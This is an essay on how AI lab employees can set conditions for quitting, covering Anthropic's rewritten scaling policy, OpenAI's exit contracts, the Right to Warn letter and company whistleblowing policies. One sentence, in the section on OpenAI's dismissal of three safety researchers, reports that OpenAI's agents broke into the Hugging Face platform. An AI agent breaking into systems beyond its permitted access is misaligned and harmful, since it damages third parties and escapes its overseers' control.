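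Vacant seats also matter. In October, one of the Trust's four seats was vacant, leaving three directors elected by the Trust and three by shareholders. The chief executive broke ties under the rules at the time, as loops points out. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters.

None of this abolished the Trust, so it didn't meet Hatfield-Dodds's condition. Someone who values the Trust as a check on executives would do better to name the power whose loss would make them quit, such as its ability to choose and remove a majority of directors without anyone else's consent. By that standard, the employee vote may already be a reason to quit.

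### What version 3 changed

Hatfield-Dodds's condition about the Responsible Scaling Policy faced a test in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy.

The previous version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Once a model passed a defined threshold of dangerous ability, it needed matching safeguards. If Anthropic couldn't provide these immediately, it had to use stopgaps that gave the same assurance. If it couldn't do that either, it would withdraw the model or, if the problem was protection against theft, delete its weights. It would also pause the training of any equally capable model until its security was good enough.

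A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without comparable safeguards. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

With version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company separated what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still wants everyone to meet the stricter standard, but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." The remaining promises to delay cover only "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress, and they depend on competitors:

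- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model, a careful rival will have one next month, and a careless rival will have one the month after. Anthropic has no significant lead, and one of its rivals is careless, so neither promise applies even if Anthropic's own safeguards are poor. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to hold the model back or change its requirements publicly. A promise to delay would matter most in a close race like this, with at least one careless company.

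The rewrite added some obligations too. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. If the company wants to go ahead largely because other companies' models create much of the danger anyway, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. Under the old policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy made such decisions and then informed the board and the Trust. In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it chooses. By July, in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it had added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it did not promise to do so.

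Anthropic (2026) attributed the change to tests that couldn't settle whether a model had passed a threshold, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that one company might be unable to build alone. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, gave another reason. Staff knew that declaring a model past the next threshold might force the company to pause, possibly for years. He felt enormous pressure to find that models fell short, though he doesn't think anyone made an unreasonable call. He also doesn't believe any frontier AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this.

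Several outside readers preferred Anthropic's candour to its earlier promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments, but that breaking them openly now shows more integrity than breaking them silently later. GovAI, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, also prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

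### Whether an amendment can break a promise

A commenter later asked Hatfield-Dodds why he didn't consider the rewrite a wilful violation. If leaders could be expected to change the policy once it became too burdensome, a condition for quitting that depended on a violation would never be met, and he would have only his general opinion of Anthropic to go on.

Hatfield-Dodds replied that "updating and violating a policy are completely different actions". He denied that his problem with the old version was its cost, and argued that following it wouldn't have led to good outcomes, given how little governments had done and how weak some competitors' commitments were. A bad update could still make him leave by convincing him that Anthropic was harmful or its leaders untrustworthy, but this one hadn't.

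He then gave examples of what would count as a violation. Anthropic might go ahead without the approval of the board and the Trust, on the argument that rivals create the danger anyway, or break its promise to delay when it has a clear lead. It might knowingly put misleading content in a risk report, hide too much of a report from outside reviewers, or retaliate against someone who reported a breach.

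Another commenter thought most people had taken the policy to mean that Anthropic wouldn't release dangerous systems, not that it wouldn't release them until it publicly changed its mind. If so, either the change broke an implied promise or Anthropic had let the public misunderstand the policy. Hatfield-Dodds's list also included misleading the public.

Hatfield-Dodds is right about the text of the old policy. It included the footnote about rivals and a procedure for changing the policy, which required the board's approval after consultation with the Trust. But a promise also depends on what people were led to believe. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had committed to pausing even if its rivals didn't,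 and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

So it is hard to argue that nobody was misled. Whether the condition was met depends largely on whether "severe or willful" applies to misleading the public or only to violating the policy, as an earlier commenter had asked. If it applies only to violations, Karnofsky's concession comes close to meeting the condition. If it applies to both, someone still has to show that the misleading was severe or willful.

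This doesn't mean Hatfield-Dodds should have resigned, since it would be strange to quit over the loss of a policy he thought wouldn't work. But that means the condition added little to his overall judgement of the company, as the first commenter suspected. His later examples are much better than the original wording, and he gave them because strangers pressed him.

Even those examples need updating, since Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Hatfield-Dodds cited the ban on retaliation by its paragraph number, which in the July version belongs to a paragraph about which employees receive the unredacted risk reports. Anthropic first promised those reports to all staff with regular clearance, but since July it has promised them to at least 200 people, with lightly redacted copies for the rest. Two hundred is less than 4% of its roughly 5,300 employees.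 Someone outside that group who has decided to quit if a report is misleading may never see the misleading passage.

### Writing a usable condition

A condition for quitting should name something the company does, because proof of danger may never arrive. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted stricter safeguards because it could no longer show that its models posed a low risk of helping people make biological or chemical weapons. More than nine months later, after a well-funded trial, Karnofsky said the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. An employee who had resolved to leave once someone proved a model dangerous would have waited that whole time. The researcher with the unfinished tests could instead resolve to leave if the company releases a model before anyone has tested it with its final safeguards.

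Some changes happen too gradually for any single event to mark them, so an employee who lists conditions for quitting also needs a date to reread the list, preferably before a large block of shares vests. Rereading it will remind them what they used to find unacceptable.

Somebody outside the company should hold a dated copy of the employee's conditions for quitting. Hatfield-Dodds can revise his conditions far more easily than Anthropic can revise its policy, since he needs no board approval and keeps no public log. The best witness owns no shares in the company and doesn't work in the industry. The employee can't show this person confidential test results, so it helps if the conditions depend on public facts. An outsider can tell whether a risk report is overdue, and a listed US company has to disclose changes to its board and charter within days.

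Hatfield-Dodds's conditions could be rewritten along these lines (the wording on the right is invented):

| Published condition | A version that is easier to check |
|---|---|
| Anthropic abolishes the Trust without a good replacement | The Trust can no longer choose and remove four of the seven directors by itself |
| Anthropic severely or wilfully violates the policy | Anthropic breaks a listed promise in version 3.4, or drops it less than six months before it would have applied |
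| Anthropic misleads the public about the policy | Anthropic leaves a false public statement uncorrected for 30 days after the employee reports it in writing |
| He loses trust in the leaders' integrity | Each March, two friends without shares hear his reasons for trusting them and are not persuaded |

Money affects whether people apply their conditions honestly. Karnofsky's account of the old policy applies to individuals too. The more they would lose by admitting that a line has been crossed, the more tempted they are to find that it hasn't. Carlsmith tries to limit this by keeping his spending and commitments low enough that he could comfortably leave and could bear a fall in the value of his shares. An employee can also attach a smaller consequence to the first breach, such as sending the board a written question with a deadline, and resign only if the answer is bad or never comes.

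Karnofsky's main objection to rigid commitments is that people make them before they know what the future will look like. A personal condition for quitting can turn out to be wrong for the same reason. The employee should then be free to change it, but should explain the change to the witness while the condition is still far from being met. A change made in the week before a release deserves much more suspicion.

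## OpenAI's exit contracts and the Right to Warn letter of 2024

An employee who quits still has to deal with the exit papers. In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, published on the news site Vox, Kelsey Piper (2024) revealed how OpenAI had used vested equity to pressure departing employees to stay silent. Five days later, Vox published many of the documents.

### What leavers had to sign

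When they joined OpenAI, employees agreed that if they left, they would sign a "general release" within sixty days or lose their profit participation units, including vested ones. These units gave them a share of OpenAI's profits, and many employees earned more from them than from salary. A general release is ordinarily a promise not to sue over past events, so a new employee who noticed the term had little reason to worry about it.

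The release that OpenAI gave employees when they left contained much more. Piper found that it forbade them to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. It also barred them from doing anything that might cost the company money or damage its reputation, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies.

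Departing employees had little time to decide whether to sign, and most gave in. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the documents expired after seven days. One person asked for another week, and OpenAI replied that they had to sign within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks, and OpenAI reminded them that not signing could affect their equity.

One man refused the first version and went to a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units and said instead that he couldn't take part in future share sales unless he signed. Since there was no other way to sell the units, he might have held units worth millions of dollars and never received any of the money. Even then, OpenAI could have said truthfully that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The founding documents of the company that held staff equity allowed both threats, because they gave OpenAI complete discretion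 over who could sell and let it reduce to zero the vested units of anyone it dismissed.

OpenAI was offering people only what they already owned, not severance pay. That is why a California employment lawyer told Vox the threat was "egregious and unusual", and why a court might not have enforced the agreement. Leopold Aschenbrenner also refused to sign, but his offer was more conventional because he did not yet own the equity. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, shortly before his first shares vested. By his account, which Mowshowitz summarises in *OpenAI #8* (2024), he could have had nearly $1 million in equity if he had signed the exit papers.

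The ban on mentioning the agreement kept all its other terms secret. Someone who had signed couldn't warn colleagues about to resign or applicants about to join. They couldn't even tell a journalist that a contract prevented them from answering. Only people who had refused to sign were free to describe the terms, and they had millions of dollars at risk.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI for two years on governance and safety, mainly on forecasting. In 2023 he told the chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company should "pivot to safety". Kokotajlo later told the New York Times that Altman claimed to agree, but that little changed. He resigned in April 2024, having lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it tried to build AI that is generally smarter than humans.

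He and his wife thought hard about the exit papers and decided his freedom to speak mattered more than the units. He told OpenAI he couldn't sign because he thought the policy was unethical. AIWI records that the units made up about 85% of the family's net worth, and that the press valued them at $1.7 million to $2 million. If both figures are right, the family would have had roughly $300,000 to $350,000 without the units.

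Kokotajlo didn't yet know what he wanted to say. He wrote that he wanted to keep the ability to criticise OpenAI in future and was "a bit scared of media attention". Even after refusing to sign the exit contract, he was bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining, so he was risking most of his family's wealth for the right to give his opinion and discuss public facts.

His posts in April didn't mention the exit agreement. On 11 May he confirmed in a comment on the forum LessWrong that he had declined to sign it, and the 85% figure spread quickly on social media. Piper's article followed on 17 May, and OpenAI contacted him within three hours. The next day Altman apologised, wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and said he hadn't known that the exit papers contained a provision for doing so.

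Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision had existed since 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. AIWI traces the practice to 2017. The documents that Vox published on 22 May made both men's explanations harder to believe. Altman had signed the holding company's papers of April 2023, which contained the clauses about vested equity, though busy executives do sign long documents without reading every clause. Kwon had signed a separation letter that said in plain language that leavers must sign the release to keep their units.

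### What OpenAI withdrew

Less than a week after Piper's article was published, OpenAI dropped terms that had been in place for at least five years. It promised never to cancel vested units, whether or not the holder had signed. It also said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers, and it released former employees from existing clauses unless OpenAI had also agreed not to criticise them.

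OpenAI was vaguer about share sales. It said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it didn't expect this to change. William Saunders, a research engineer who had left OpenAI in February 2024, complained in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that the company still hadn't said whether it might bar its critics from selling. Former staff have sold shares since then, including in the buyback of August 2026, but that doesn't show that OpenAI could never exclude a critic.

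The secrecy clause also stayed in force for a while after OpenAI released former employees from the non-disparagement clause. In *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong discussion, one former employee describes being free to criticise OpenAI but not to say that the agreement had existed. This person stayed silent, then asked the personnel department for permission to mention it and got it. Others may not have asked. AIWI counted five people who had disclosed their release, while more than 500 may have signed the agreement.

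The change mattered for people who knew they were free to speak. In April 2025, twelve former employees asked a federal judge to let them give their views in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Fortune, their brief accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit roots. Under the old terms, a former employee who had signed an exit contract would have risked every unit they owned by joining the brief.

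In a letter dated 1 July 2024, a lawyer for "one or more anonymous and confidential" OpenAI whistleblowers also asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from reporting to regulators. The letter referred to a formal complaint the whistleblowers had recently filed, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* (2024). Five senators then wrote to Altman. In August Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) asked OpenAI whether it had removed the restrictions and, if so, for copies of the new agreements.

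AIWI found no public record of SEC action on the complaint, though the agency may have looked into it privately. Even if the complaint had fully succeeded, it would have achieved less than Kokotajlo wanted, because the relevant rules protect reports to the authorities, not criticism in a newspaper. Bullock and Arnold point out that OpenAI's promises didn't change the law, so another frontier AI company could still have offered its staff a similar contract.

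### Four principles

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Kokotajlo and Daniel Ziegler, a former OpenAI engineer, organised it, and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig represented the group without charge. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to give his name. He said he had nothing to warn about at the time and had signed partly to show that the letter wasn't only about OpenAI.

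The signatories argued that companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that confidentiality agreements leave employees nobody to warn except the company that may be ignoring the problem. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help much, since many of the dangers weren't illegal. The letter therefore asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. They won't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or other vested benefits.
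2. They will provide a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. They will support a culture of open criticism, in which staff and former staff can raise concerns about risks with the public as well as with those three bodies, as long as trade secrets stay protected.
4. They won't retaliate against anyone who publicly shares confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. Once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should try it first. Until then, they should remain free to go to the public.

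Saunders, who signed the letter, explained what information each principle covers and gave examples of how a fictional company, AICorp, could follow or break it.

| Principle | Information covered | Complies | Doesn't comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Criticism | Public facts and personal opinions | (Saunders gives no example) | OpenAI threatens to cancel leavers' vested equity |
| 2. Anonymous route | Confidential information relevant to the concern | A report goes at the same moment to every director, to a regulator if relevant, and to a technical expert at a government body with no regulatory power | A hotline reaches a single director, who can identify the caller and bury the complaint |
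| 3. Open criticism | The same, without trade secrets | Each month AICorp encourages staff to post about their safety work, including its failures | AICorp does this but quietly reprimands anyone who posts something negative |
| 4. Public disclosure | Any confidential information relevant to the concern | An employee gets no answer within the promised 30 days, then tells a reporter as little as necessary | An employee ignores a working process and posts an angry thread that includes trade secrets |

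Several of his other examples also describe employees who abuse the system. One employee uses the anonymous form to pass on trade secrets unrelated to any danger, hoping they will leak. Another uses the monthly posts to attack her manager. Saunders didn't think the principles should protect either of them.

The researcher with the unfinished cyberattack tests could use all four principles. Under the first, the researcher could leave and then give the opinion that the company releases models too quickly. Under the second, the researcher could send the test results anonymously to the board and a regulator. Under the third, the researcher could tell the public that nobody had repeated the tests with the final safeguards, without revealing how the safeguards work. If nobody answered, the fourth would protect the researcher's right to publish the results themselves. But Saunders's example gives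 the company thirty days to reply, and the release is in ten days. To prevent harm, the process would need a much shorter deadline when a release is close.

### Secrets and mistakes

Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, thought the letter was a serious error, though he accepted that the field needed some protection for whistleblowers. In remarks quoted by Mowshowitz, he objected that the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche to make disclosures at will", based only on their own judgement. He also argued that confidential information from these companies can be dangerous. For example, a researcher who published full test results might show attackers how to get harmful help from the model.

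He also thought it would damage an understanding that had worked well. Staff could freely voice worries about catastrophe in public, with their leaders' support, as long as they kept the company's secrets. He argued that a letter covering only criticism that revealed no confidential material would have been enough.

The exit contracts count against that argument. OpenAI may well have tolerated worried employees while they worked there, but until two weeks earlier it had asked them never to criticise the company after they left. Four of Achiam's colleagues also evidently didn't feel safe signing their names.

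His narrower proposal would also leave employees with little evidence to offer. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), a column published on the day of the letter, criticized the signatories for giving almost no specifics. Kokotajlo's one concrete allegation in the New York Times that day was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. But the columnist conceded that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail. Critics can't reasonably demand details from employees and also insist that they reveal nothing confidential, so employees need someone to whom they are allowed to show the details.

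The signatories relied mainly on the independent organisation in their second principle to deal with mistaken employees and leaks. Its staff would have technical knowledge, a duty to protect secrets, and no financial reason to play a problem down. They could tell an employee who had misunderstood a test that there was no cause for alarm. Saunders suggested that if the organisation received several serious reports, it could announce that it had received confidential concerns and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly on a particular issue, without publishing the evidence. This is a good answer to most of the worry about mistaken employees and much of the worry about leaks.

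Bullock and Arnold reasonably warn that a whistleblower law written too broadly could let disgruntled staff hand technical secrets to competitors. The letter excludes trade secrets from its third principle, and Saunders defines them fairly narrowly, as information about how a system works that would help a rival copy it and take away the company's advantage. An executive's remark that the company doesn't care whether its model is fair would be confidential but not a trade secret. Companies tend to prefer a wider definition. OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets, according to The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*.

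None of these answers fully resolves the problem with the fourth principle, because the letter doesn't say who decides that a process has failed. Saunders's thirty days settle the case where nobody replies, but not the harder one where the company gives a polite, well-argued reply and goes ahead anyway. The company will usually think that it listened and disagreed, while the employee may feel that being heard and overruled on a lethal risk is the kind of failure the principle was meant for.

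Mowshowitz considered the first three principles uncontroversial but thought the fourth was "asking a lot" and might not be a good idea. He preferred to keep the rule against leaks and accept that in an extreme emergency a person should break it and take the consequences, which others could later soften. He called this a duty to warn. It would discourage frivolous leaks, but it demands great courage, and a person who turns out to be right faces the same consequences at first as one who turns out to be wrong. He also said that companies may stop hiring safety researchers who reserve the right to publish company secrets.

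A better version of the fourth principle would let the independent organisation decide whether a disclosure is protected. If its experts agreed that the danger was serious and the company's response inadequate, the employee could disclose what they considered necessary and keep their job. An employee who disclosed information without that agreement would not have this protection. The signatories might find this too restrictive, but a company could accept it without letting each employee judge their own case.

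### What the companies have adopted

OpenAI made no new commitments in its first response to the letter. A spokeswoman said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. She also mentioned an anonymous hotline that had been open since April. Google declined to comment.

Of the letter's proposals, the ban on non-disparagement agreements has made the most progress. OpenAI had dropped its standard clause before the letter appeared. In July 2024, after LessWrong users discussed similar terms in Anthropic's severance agreements, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had been removing them since 1 June. He said that people who had signed were free to say so, and that Anthropic wouldn't enforce the old agreements.

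Google DeepMind has moved more slowly. Some of its London staff have contracts that ban them for life from criticising Google. They began checking their contracts after Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who left in October 2026 over the company's military work, told the BBC that she had decided to ignore hers. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post investigation, reports that Google says it doesn't enforce the clause against former employees. In contracts for new hires, the ban now ends when the job does. Google hasn't changed the old contracts, and even the new wording seems to ban criticism during employment, which would also breach the first principle.

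Dozens of employees joined an internal discussion about the clause, and some compared it to Orwell's *1984*. One told the Post that if Google couldn't enforce it, "the reason is to basically intimidate people" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*). Google could resolve this with a short letter releasing everyone from the clause, as OpenAI did for most of its former staff in 2024. An executive's assurance would protect employees less, because a later executive could withdraw it.

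In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced limits on non-disclosure agreements to protect victims of crime and workplace harassment. These limits may not protect a researcher who is worried about a model's test results, because that researcher is not a victim of either. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive who says she can't discuss her own legal dispute with Meta, urged Burnham to make the change retrospective and to protect people who warn about AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Wynn-Williams on UK NDA Ban* (2026).

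AIWI cites January 2026 scores from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, on whether companies state that their agreements can't prevent whistleblowing about safety. Anthropic got ten out of ten, and OpenAI and Google got seven. Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba got zero because they had disclosed no such protection.

On the second principle, companies have built part of what the letter asked for. OpenAI has its hotline and a published policy on raising concerns, Anthropic has described its own policy, and Google says staff have internal channels. But AIWI assessed OpenAI's policy and found no clear separation between the people who handle a complaint and the company's lawyers, personnel department and executives. These channels are still far from Saunders's example, in which a regulator and an outside expert get the report at the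 same time as the board. Some companies have resisted even publishing their policies. When AIWI campaigned for publication in 2025, one of them, which The Information doesn't name, sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

A culture of open criticism is harder to check than a contract. Carlsmith's terms with Anthropic support such a culture to some extent, because they let him publish without approval on anything except his own work there. A dispute at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 suggests that employees' freedom to criticise the company may be limited. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the beginning of October. It said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures and called this a "breach of trust", according to ABC News's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

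Korbak, Balesni and Wang deny OpenAI's accusations and say they don't believe they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Turner, Scorah and Koch, 2026) reports that Korbak had been a point of contact for an independent evaluator investigating how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says she opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes. Turner, Scorah and Koch help whistleblowers and clearly side with the researchers, and OpenAI hasn't published its evidence.

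If Balesni's account is accurate, OpenAI punished the kind of conversation that the third principle was meant to protect. If the researchers passed on trade secrets, the principle wouldn't cover them. Nobody outside can tell which is true, so other employees will probably assume that talking to evaluators is risky and do it less.

No frontier AI company is known to have adopted the fourth principle. Companies' protections against retaliation cover internal reports and reports to government agencies, but not the public release of confidential evidence after those reports fail to bring action. The federal whistleblower bill that Senator Grassley introduced in 2025 wouldn't protect such a release either, because, as Bullock and Arnold note, it doesn't cover disclosures to the media or watchdog groups. Congress hadn't passed the bill by August 2026, when *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection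 Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) called for a stronger version.

Signing the letter doesn't seem to have ended the career of any of the seven people who gave their names. Nanda still leads a research team at Google DeepMind, and Kokotajlo runs a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress. Saunders and Ziegler now work at Anthropic. But the letter revealed no confidential information, so their experience is weak evidence of what would happen to an employee who revealed some.

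## Raising a concern inside the company

Most people who find something wrong at work tell someone inside the company first. About three-quarters of people who had won SEC whistleblower awards by 2021 had done so, as AIWI notes in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). AIWI adds that people who first reported internally account for 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC has documented. Part of the reason is that an employer can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about, so an employee who reports internally is trusting the company not to retaliate.

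### Two disputed departures

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, wrote a paper with several co-authors on the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they pick up from training text. According to AIWI, her manager had approved the paper before executives blocked its publication. Google told her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. She set conditions for staying, including that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper and what they had said. She wrote that if Google didn't meet the conditions, she would agree on a leaving date. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately.

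Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that a paper Timnit Gebru had co-written ignored too much relevant research, and that reviewers needed two weeks but had received it only a day before its deadline. Members of Gebru's team denied that Google normally enforced the two-week rule. Google also objected to an email in which Gebru had criticised its diversity efforts to colleagues. Gebru says Google fired her.

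It seems fairer to say that Google ended her employment, because she had only offered to negotiate a leaving date and Google chose the date itself. It is less clear whether executives blocked the paper for its quality or because it criticised a technology Google was building into its search engine. The case shows that telling an employer in writing what would make you quit is risky, because the company can then remove a critic and call it a resignation.

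Leopold Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he had written a memo in 2023 arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. He said he showed it to colleagues and some of the leadership, and sent it to members of the board after a serious security incident a few weeks later. He said the personnel department then gave him a formal warning. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, and he refused to sign its exit papers.

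OpenAI said it dismissed Aschenbrenner for leaking information. He agrees that he shared a document with three outside researchers, but says that it contained ideas about safety preparations, that he had removed the sensitive parts, and that staff often asked outsiders for feedback in this way. He also says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him, rather than warning him again, because of the security memo. OpenAI denies that the concerns he raised, including those he took to the board, led to his departure.

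Neither side disputes the memo, the shared document or the dismissal, but they disagree about how sensitive the document was and whether the memo contributed to the dismissal. Outsiders haven't seen enough of either text to judge. Both explanations for the dismissal could be partly true, since a company already annoyed with an employee may look harder for a breach and punish it more severely.

In January 2026, OpenAI also gave an unrelated reason, sexual discrimination, for dismissing Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT (Future of Life Institute, *AI Safety Index*, 2026). She denies the allegation. Her dismissal and those of three safety researchers that autumn begin to look like a pattern, but people at OpenAI argue about safety constantly, so many of those it dismisses for good reasons will also have objected to something. To tell whether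 the objections led to the dismissals, an outsider would have to know how OpenAI treats the same breaches by people who have never complained.

### What the companies promise

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024 and replaced it in January 2026 with a version four times as long (OpenAI, 2026). In December 2025, Anthropic published only its process for reporting breaches of its safety framework. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have released fragments of their policies. Much of what outsiders know about these policies comes from the companies' own answers to surveys, including the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025).

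| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees, contractors and anyone else working for it | Employees and directors, and apparently research partners | Google's employees and contract workers | Employees | Employees |
| About what | Misconduct, or any worry that its AI could cause harm | Breaches of its safety framework; unpublished policies cover other matters | Lawbreaking, breaches of its safety framework and other safety concerns | Breaches of its safety framework and catastrophic dangers (process still in development in mid-2026) | Lawbreaking |
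| Who receives the report | A manager, the compliance team or a hotline, among others | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if it concerns that officer | A manager, the personnel department or a helpline | In the end, a governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk | A manager, the lawyers or the personnel department |
| Anonymous? | Yes, and investigators can write back | Yes, and investigators can write back | Yes | Planned | Yes, with no stated technical protection |
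| Deadlines | For misconduct only | None published | None published | None published | None |
| Outside bodies | Any government authority, without telling OpenAI first | Government authorities | Government authorities, and by its own account others if internal channels fail | Government authorities | Government authorities |

An OpenAI employee needs to know whether they are reporting misconduct, which includes breaking the law or deliberately breaking the company's AI safety policies. OpenAI aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two working days and give an update within thirty days. One of its investigation teams interviews the people involved and decides whether anyone broke a rule, and the employee hears the outcome as far as privacy allows. For some kinds of complaint, OpenAI may check about a month after closing the case whether the employee has suffered retaliation.

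OpenAI handles concerns about a model's safety differently. It sets no deadline and writes that the process is "not considered a formal investigation". The compliance team consults experts and asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If so, the team can close the matter even though the employee may be right about the danger. If not, it can take the concern to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or the board's safety committee. OpenAI promises to tell the employee when the review has ended, but doesn't promise to tell them what was decided.

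Suppose the researcher with the unfinished cyberattack tests works at OpenAI and writes to the hotline on Monday. If the company's safety framework requires those tests and someone has knowingly skipped them, this is a report of misconduct, and the researcher should get an acknowledgement by Wednesday. The thirty-day update could still arrive three weeks after the release. If the manager has only judged the risk acceptable, the compliance team may well conclude that the manager was entitled to make that decision. The researcher should therefore name any rule that someone has broken and put the release date in the first line.

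The policy has other weak points. OpenAI doesn't count "honest feedback or performance management" as retaliation, which is reasonable, but a resentful manager could describe retaliation in those terms. The policy also lists unauthorised disclosure and taking company documents outside OpenAI's computer systems as misconduct, unless the law protects the employee. Someone who takes copies of test results home as evidence may therefore break the same policy they are relying on. When announcing the new version, OpenAI (2026) repeated that confidentiality agreements still forbid revealing trade secrets except in a protected disclosure.

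Anthropic's process gives one person more power. The Responsible Scaling Officer in December 2025 was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder. Kaplan has the standing to delay a release, so a convincing report could have an effect within days. But he also helps run the company that wants to release the model. A report about him goes to the president, another co-founder. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic no points for a separate channel for complaints about executives, such as a direct line to a board committee. The Long-Term Benefit Trust would be a good recipient for reports about either of them, since its members don't work for the company.

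Meta's planned process has the same problem. It would send every report to the Chief AI Officer, who is responsible for building the models and so is unlikely to be neutral about delaying one.

Anonymity protects employees on small teams less than it seems to. Anthropic takes anonymous reports through an outside provider, NAVEX, and OpenAI says it can't access data that would identify people who use its hotline. But if only six people have seen the cyberattack results, a report that describes them precisely enough to be useful must have come from one of those six. If only one of them argued with the manager on Friday, the manager can probably guess who wrote it.

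### How outside assessors rate the policies

The Future of Life Institute scores each company from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, taken largely from international whistleblowing standards, with some added about AI. In summer 2026, Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 0.

The Future of Life Institute scores companies' whistleblowing policies and gives zero on any point where it finds no information, so the scores partly measure openness. Meta scored 2.2 in the institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) and more than doubled that within about seven months. In between, it answered the institute's survey, after not doing so the previous time. Its treatment of critics hadn't obviously improved. Meta was still enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, who could owe $50,000 for each breach, and the institute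 writes that this undermines Meta's reasonable scores.

Survey answers can also overstate how well a company protects its staff. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked whether companies protect staff who go to outsiders, such as regulators, journalists or campaign groups, when internal channels fail. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all chose the strongest answer, though OpenAI added a note that mentioned only government agencies. By the next assessment the institute could read Anthropic's published policy, and it gave Anthropic zero for protecting disclosures to the media. OpenAI got five. Google kept full marks, but nobody outside the company can read the policy behind its answer, so the score isn't a reliable guide for employees considering talking to a newspaper. The institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) had asked Google DeepMind to publish a full policy, but it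 still hadn't done so a year later.

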